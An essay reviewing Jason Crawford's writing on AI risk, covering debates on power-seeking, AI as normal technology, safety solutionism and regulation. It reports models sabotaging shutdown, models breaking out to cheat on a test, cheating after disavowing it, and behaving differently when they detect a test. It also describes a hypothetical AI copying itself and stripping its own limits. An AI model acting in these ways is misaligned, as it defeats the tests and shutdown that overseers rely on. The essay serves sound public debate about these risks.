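Crawford could see an innocent goal turning dangerous only if the system faced extreme pressure to optimise. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. It makes them, then keeps checking them with ever more resources, because each check makes success slightly more certain. Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, describes a machine that must keep one button pressed and uses up the energy of another star to gain a decimal place of certainty. Crawford points out that nobody would profit from building such systems. They use vast resources for slight gains in certainty, whereas the AI that businesses want will understand return on investment.

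A LessWrong commenter replied that Crawford was wrong about the source of the pressure to optimise, which could come from desires the AI's makers never meant to give it. Nobody knows how to shape those desires precisely. They may seem absurd to us, but they could keep driving the AI, just as a person who has eaten 40,000 meals still wants another. The commenter agreed that no one has an economic reason to build an AI that kills everybody, but argued that companies do have a reason to build AI that cares about results and finds unexpected ways to get them, because only such an AI could found a company or run a research programme.

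Return on investment offers less protection than Crawford supposed. It would stop an AI from burning a star to guard a button, but not from taking power that was useful and easy to get. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who commented on a draft of the essay, made a similar point. A designer can build penalties into the goal so that the AI stops checking at a sensible point, but if the AI finds a worthwhile way to gain power that carries no penalty, it has every reason to use it.

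Crawford had considered the idea that a moderate AI might build an extreme one to do its work, and dismissed it as speculation based on more speculation. The LessWrong commenter tried to make the idea sound ordinary with the example of an AI that finds all effort slightly unpleasant and so never overdoes anything. It could still rent a server, copy itself and remove the laziness from the copy. People do something similar when they take a stimulant to get through work they can't otherwise concentrate on.

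Another LessWrong reader asked the commenter what it would mean to avoid power-seeking AI. A developer might avoid building it, but others could still do so. The commenter had discussed only what a developer could avoid building, because that was Crawford's subject, but expected human extinction even if developers learned to build safe AI. Crawford had asked only whether careful people could use AI safely, and allowed that reckless or malicious use might pose unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz thought that this narrower question left out the larger problem, because systems that don't seek power may lose out to systems that do.

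### The argument in 2026

Thorstad (2026) makes a more rigorous case for Crawford's scepticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that are often conflated: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument for extinction risk needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

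Thorstad also goes further than Crawford in criticising the theorem by Turner and colleagues. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the simplified case above, with four sheep-counting states against the room's two places, sleep would be the best choice for two-thirds of the possible orderings. Either designers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states amount to the same thing, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents want. Training also doesn't pick values at random. If somebody shuffled the values that a decent person attaches to helping an old lady, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, most of the results would favour a crime, but decent people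 don't avoid crime by mere luck.

Crawford is less convincing on whether AI will have bad goals to begin with. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits is far from the best, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sound moral reasons. But METR found in 2025 that models which disavowed cheating when asked still cheated. Crawford himself had objected in 2023 to a study in which Anthropic researchers found that language models expressed a desire for wealth and survival in multiple-choice tests. He said such answers don't show what a model would secretly plan to do. By the same standard, GPT-4o's answer doesn't show what it would refuse to do.

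Behaviour is better evidence, and there is now more of it. The evaluators Crawford cited in 2023 had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. In tests since 2025, some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down while others have complied, according to *Power-Seeking AI*, a summary of the research. When OpenAI's models broke out, they apparently did so to cheat on a test. If so, they sought power as a means to an ordinary end, much as Omohundro predicted. Crawford's description of power-seeking AI as "no more than a thought experiment" is therefore out of date. The question is now one of degree, though Thorstad's distinction still stands because a break-out of that kind falls far short of disempowering humanity.

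### Normal technology

In 2025 two groups publicly disagreed in the way Crawford had in mind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one side in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species, and compare it instead with electricity and the internet. They therefore expect its effects to take decades. After Edison's first central generating station opened, factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it.

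Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, defends the species comparison in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It answers that one can argue over whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but not over whether he was cleverer than a tree shrew.

The two sides choose different precedents even within medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They argue that such failures make institutions cautious. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions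 to approve it. A hospital buying an expensive system and a doctor typing a question into a chatbot belong to different reference classes, and the second looks like the better guide to how people have adopted language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class, and conclude that probability estimates for it are too poorly grounded to guide policy. This may seem inconsistent with their heavy use of electricity as a precedent, but they could fairly answer that there are many known cases of industries adopting new technologies and none of a species building its own successor.

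Yet the disagreement seems to start before the choice between comparing AI to electricity and comparing it to a rival species. The AI Futures Project traces it to a forecast. Its members expect AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not. Expecting that loop is a reason to prefer the comparison to a rival species, so anyone who changed their mind about the forecast would have reason to reconsider which comparison to use.

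The question that Crawford had called the deepest crux underlies the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements settled the matter. They call such risks speculative because more research might show that the true risk is zero. The forecasters reply that people reasoned this way about COVID-19 in early 2020, when predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions, and that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it. They still consider Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies, because both sides want AI companies to be more open, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

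## Safety as a part of progress

Crawford never mentions progress studies in the lenses essay, but a reader could guess his sympathies from the technologies he groups with AI. Cars, planes, drugs and radiation all killed people in their early years, and societies kept them and made them safer. A writer who wanted to stop AI might have started with asbestos or leaded petrol. Crawford also hopes that people will learn from the past, but he assumes they will have time to apply what they learn.

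He stated his position that June in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, on the blog of The Roots of Progress. He asked people who favour technology, and are tempted to spend their energy rebutting predictions of doom, to admit that the risks are real and help find and fix them. Crawford calls this attitude solutionism, and contrasts it with the complacency of people who play down the danger and the defeatism of people whose only remedy is to slow down or stop.

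### Why enthusiasts should want safety

Crawford mainly argues that safety is something people achieve. For most of history, fire, flood, famine and disease could kill anyone without warning. Technology has removed much of the threat from those dangers but added new ones, such as boiler explosions, plane crashes and toxic chemicals. If progress means longer and safer lives as well as more wealth, the inventor of the seat belt contributed to the car's progress just as the designer of its engine did.

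People used to make technology safer by finding and fixing the causes of disasters after they happened. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost their hands to radiation damage. Companies sold cars without seat belts and drugs without tests. Crawford considers fixing problems afterward a reliable method, but people had to die first. During the twentieth century, societies increasingly demanded tests beforehand. He thinks this is rational, because one more danger hardly mattered when cholera or a fall from a horse might kill you any week, but a dangerous new machine stands out in a safe world.

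Crawford criticizes some of what people do in the name of safety, but he wants to reform the culture of safety, not abolish it. He blames excessive caution for stunting nuclear power and stopping useful clinical trials. In the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one British critic hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford also notes that companies sometimes join sincere campaigners in calling for rules because the rules would keep out competitors.

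His other argument is political. Most people won't take technologists seriously if they deny obvious risks, and if nobody offers worried people a plan that lets AI development continue, they will adopt one that doesn't. He feared an agency that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system and delay AI for decades, as regulators had delayed nuclear power. He preferred the US Department of Transportation's approach to self-driving cars, which companies were deploying cautiously and in small steps.

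This is sound tactical advice, but it would be equally sound for someone who privately thought there was no risk. A company could follow it by publishing a long safety document and changing nothing. The political reason should therefore remain secondary, as Crawford says it is.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that solutionism and optimism are independent of each other. An optimistic solutionist thinks that almost any serious attempt at safety will work and that mistakes will do little harm. A pessimistic one thinks that safe AI is possible but very hard, that the first ten ideas will fail for complicated reasons, and that a single mistake could doom everyone. The commenter, who held the pessimistic view, suggested that such a person might try to halt AI until someone learns how to build it safely.

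The commenter compared this to the search for fertiliser. Around 1900, scientists feared that the world would run short of usable nitrogen, until chemists learned to make ammonia from air. The difficulty of the chemistry did not depend on anyone's attitude. If the chemistry had been harder, it would have been sensible to ration nitrogen and fund a huge research programme.

The commenter is right. Crawford says that people should identify risks to make technology safer, not to slow it down, but whether it can be made safer without slowing it down depends on how hard the problem is. He also admires at least one halt. *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, describes how biologists realised early on that new techniques for recombining DNA might create dangerous pathogens. They called for a voluntary moratorium on certain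 experiments until experts could discuss the risks. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, they agreed on levels of risk and precautions for each. That pause covered a few kinds of experiment and ended with a set of rules, whereas a pause on AI until somebody solves alignment might never end. This is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but not for ruling out pauses in general.

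### Who made the earlier technologies safe

In the same chapter, Crawford gives his most detailed evidence that technical work creates safety. People expected electricity to prevent fires by replacing open flames, but at first it caused more fires, and some insurers suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the losses to faulty products and wiring. Insurers then sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) to test electrical goods. One toaster it tested, meant to sell for ten cents, was engulfed in flames within six minutes. By 1923 UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance, and buyers would pay noticeably more for a product with its label.

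Crawford describes the outside organisations that test AI models before release as the Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) of AI, but UL had two advantages that they lack. The insurers who sponsored UL had a strong reason to want honest tests because they paid for fire damage, whereas no insurer would survive to pay for the worst outcomes of AI. UL could also buy a toaster in a shop and send inspectors to the factory, while METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol only with OpenAI's cooperation.

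His other two histories give governments a larger part than his conclusion does. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. Crawford rightly points out that the law didn't tell anyone how to run such a test. Scientists spent two decades working out how many animals to use, of which species, and for how long. But they worked at the Food and Drug Administration, a government approval agency. In the smog history, the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small catalytic device for cleaning exhaust in 1954, but catalytic converters became standard on new cars only in 1975, after clean air laws had pushed manufacturers into intense research.

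Crawford concludes that activists and governments can help once a problem has appeared, but that preventing problems depends on researchers, who see them first. In both cases, though, companies had little reason to pay for the research until a law gave them one. This is a reason to doubt that AI developers will do enough of it unprompted.

### Four levels of safety

Even people who want safety may mean different things by it. Crawford proposed a safety scale for any technology in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, also from June 2023.

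| Level | How safe it is | Example | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | The most destructive weapons of war | Even the most careful design leads to a takeover, so development should stop |
| 2 | Safe only in very careful hands | Flying a commercial airliner | A few companies control it and offer access online |
| 3 | Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | Driving a car | The biggest danger is a terrorist or mad scientist |
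| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | Many household goods | No special precautions are needed |

Roughly speaking, societies ban technologies at level 1, restrict those at level 2 to trained professionals, and let almost anyone use those at level 3, perhaps with a licence. Crawford thought level 4 would be hard to achieve through AI design alone, and that the whole world's security would have to improve.

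The scale can resolve some disagreements that the lenses can't. Suppose one person calls AI safe because trained professionals can avoid the known traps, and another calls it dangerous because a criminal could do great harm with it. If AI is at level 2 or 3, both are right. Crawford suggests drawing a line somewhere on the scale and asking which side AI falls on. This replaces the question of what AI resembles with the question of who could use it without disaster, which people can at least look for evidence about.

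Crawford does not explicitly rate AI in this essay. He says the strongest believers in doom place it at level 1, but a month later he argued that their case that AI would seek power was weak. Since he also considered level 4 hard to reach, he seems to have placed AI at level 2 or 3.

Level 3 includes malicious use, which none of Crawford's lenses did, but it puts the terrorist in the same category as the careless driver. Crawford admits that accidents and deliberate misuse might need separate scales, and the case of a drug-design system that generated designs for nerve agents suggests that they do. A list of such molecules might be very useful to a poisoner but is unlikely to lead to harm through a chemist's carelessness.

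One of his examples has the same problem. He says that anything passengers may take on an aeroplane is certainly at level 4, but that includes laptops, which criminals use to shut down hospitals. A laptop's safety depends largely on its software and its user. Crawford allows for this when he says that safety belongs to a technology in its social setting, with its laws and customs, and not to the technology alone. "AI" is therefore too broad to rate. The bicycle maker's system might be at level 4 while it only compares quotations for a director to read, and at level 2 once it can spend the company's money.

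### The exchange with Clara Collier

In June 2024 *Asterisk* published the dialogue between Crawford and its editor, Clara Collier, who spoke for effective altruism. They agreed more than the title, a joke about a war, would suggest, but Crawford saw several differences between the movements. He said that effective altruists will trust a calculation that contradicts their intuition, while people in progress studies distrust long chains of modelling and often refuse to estimate the probability of doom. Effective altruists tend to want educated experts to set the direction, while his own side would let many people try things and see what works. Effective altruists also worry about what could go wrong with a new technology, while his side gets excited about what could go right. He suspected that this last difference was one of temperament, in which case there may be no underlying disagreement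 that argument could resolve.

Crawford also thinks effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, so that slowing it might at best gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. He sees it as fragile, because most inventive periods in history soon died out. Someone who shares his view has a reason to fear even a brief pause, since progress might not start again.

His policy proposals were specific. He supported:

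- thorough testing of models before release, and monitoring afterwards;
- plans like responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable;
- better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them.

Crawford opposed new government agencies for AI, especially any that had to approve systems before release or demanded proof of safety. He also opposed licences for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs, and a global system for tracking them, which he thought would require a frightening expansion of surveillance.

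Collier agreed that estimates of the probability of doom can give a false sense of rigour, but she rejected the claim that nobody can know anything about it. Most arguments about AI risk, she said, are about how existing systems might develop over the next few years or decades. Someone who calls this unknowable has to say that runaway progress and centuries of business as usual are equally unpredictable. They could instead say that the case against doom is overwhelming, but they would have to defend that claim with evidence. This is a good answer to Crawford's appeal to Knightian uncertainty, at least for forecasts only a few years ahead.

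She also questioned whether society's only choice is between more progress and less. Effective altruists favour differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for example by developing vaccines for neglected diseases before tools that could help make bioweapons. Crawford agreed that people can and should do this. But he complained that he heard the idea praised in the abstract far more often than he saw anyone work out what to do in a particular field, and that without such detail it slides into calls for a general pause. Collier had mentioned that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought people might need to build advanced AI sooner as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a sign of how hard it is to know which technologies to speed up.

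Collier conceded that the overregulation of American nuclear power was a terrible mistake, and that people who raise the alarm about a real risk can't easily control how strongly others react. But she thought competent, knowledgeable regulators could be good for an industry, and gave aviation as an example.

Crawford didn't reply to that point, and his own scale makes it harder to dismiss. His examples of level 2 are flying an airliner and running a power plant. Governments license pilots, certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and license the operators of nuclear reactors. If AI belongs at level 2, the natural precedents include the kind of approval agency he opposes. He could answer that aviation regulators had decades of crashes to learn from, and that an agency founded before anyone knows which tests matter would demand the wrong ones. But that would be an objection to acting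 too early, and it would weaken as the tests improved.

American policy has since moved towards what he opposed, though not through a new agency. A June 2026 executive order called for voluntary government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

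### Crawford's view in 2025 and 2026

Crawford finished serialising the manifesto in October 2025. According to Freethink's hopeful summary of the manifesto's chapter on AI, the technology will let people learn any subject and start any business if they get it right. In November, Crawford spoke at the Berkman Klein Center's AI Triad event. The other two speakers came from organisations that fit the sceptics and the people who fear existential risk, so he presumably appeared as the accelerationist. That label fits his hopes for AI better than the policies he supports, since he had been asking for tests and safeguards for more than two years.

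In January 2026 Crawford returned to his case for solutionism with *No silver bullet*, a history of fire safety. Great fires burned Rome in AD 64, London in 1666 and Chicago in 1871. Crawford credits the end of such fires to a combination of steam pumps, hydrants, telephones, sprinklers, electric light, brick walls, building codes and professional fire brigades, rather than to any single invention. He expects AI safety to develop in the same gradual way, and he criticises people in the field who dismiss any measure that wouldn't work against the most powerful AI imaginable.

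Crawford is surely right that a partial safeguard is better than none. If three independent safeguards each stop nine failures in ten, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But an AI agent, unlike a fire, might look for the gaps in its safeguards. The safeguards may not be independent either, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a dozen tests as easily as one. In February, Crawford relayed the news that Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, had declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

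Fire is also an awkward precedent for testing beforehand, because people learned about fire safety mostly from destructive fires. Builders learned to provide enough exits and keep the doors unlocked after deadly fires at a Chicago theatre in 1903 and a New York garment factory in 1911. Crawford acknowledges that some AI disasters might be too catastrophic to learn from. He still finds all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive, but he doesn't explain how a gradual method would deal with such a disaster.

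Another January essay, about nature rather than AI, bears on his second lens. In it Crawford argues that people can control a complex system without predicting it, as long as they know how much it varies. Engineers can't predict the next flood, but they can estimate the worst one in a century and build the levee higher. This view is more hopeful than his 2023 warning that nobody can fully understand how a complex system might fail. For AI, however, the long records needed for such estimates don't exist, for example on markets full of purchasing agents.

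Crawford's view of the danger has shifted a little. Before the lenses essay, a reader of the Progress Forum asked him about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superhuman AI, in an exchange recorded in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*. Crawford replied that such scenarios were too speculative to reason about well. He thought it more likely that AI would gradually come to run markets, factories and vehicles, then encounter a situation unlike any in its training and crash the whole economy, making the Great Depression "look like a picnic".

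In February 2026, Crawford commented on Anthropic research suggesting that powerful AI might fail incoherently, causing something like industrial accidents, instead of single-mindedly pursuing a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated such accidents, which fits his earlier answer. But he added that AI was rapidly becoming more coherent, and so better able to pursue a wrong goal, which made the classic fear of misalignment no less worrying than before. He didn't say how much it had worried him before, but in 2023 he had treated power-seeking AI as a thought experiment, and now he was defending the older fear against a less alarming theory.

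By then he was supervising AI agents himself. In March he described six weeks of building software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He had suggested starting with a written specification, but the agent replied that this was too much process. The app worked at first but later developed many bugs, and Crawford discovered that the agent had not been writing automated tests, a very basic practice. He taught it the habits of a professional software team and compared it to a clever engineer fresh out of college. The episode was a small example of both his software and agent lenses, and he responded much as his rule on power and scrutiny would suggest.

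He appears not to have changed his position on policy. None of the headlines in The Roots of Progress's newsletter between April and early September 2026 concerns AI safety. MIT Press expects to publish a revised version of the manifesto in early 2027.
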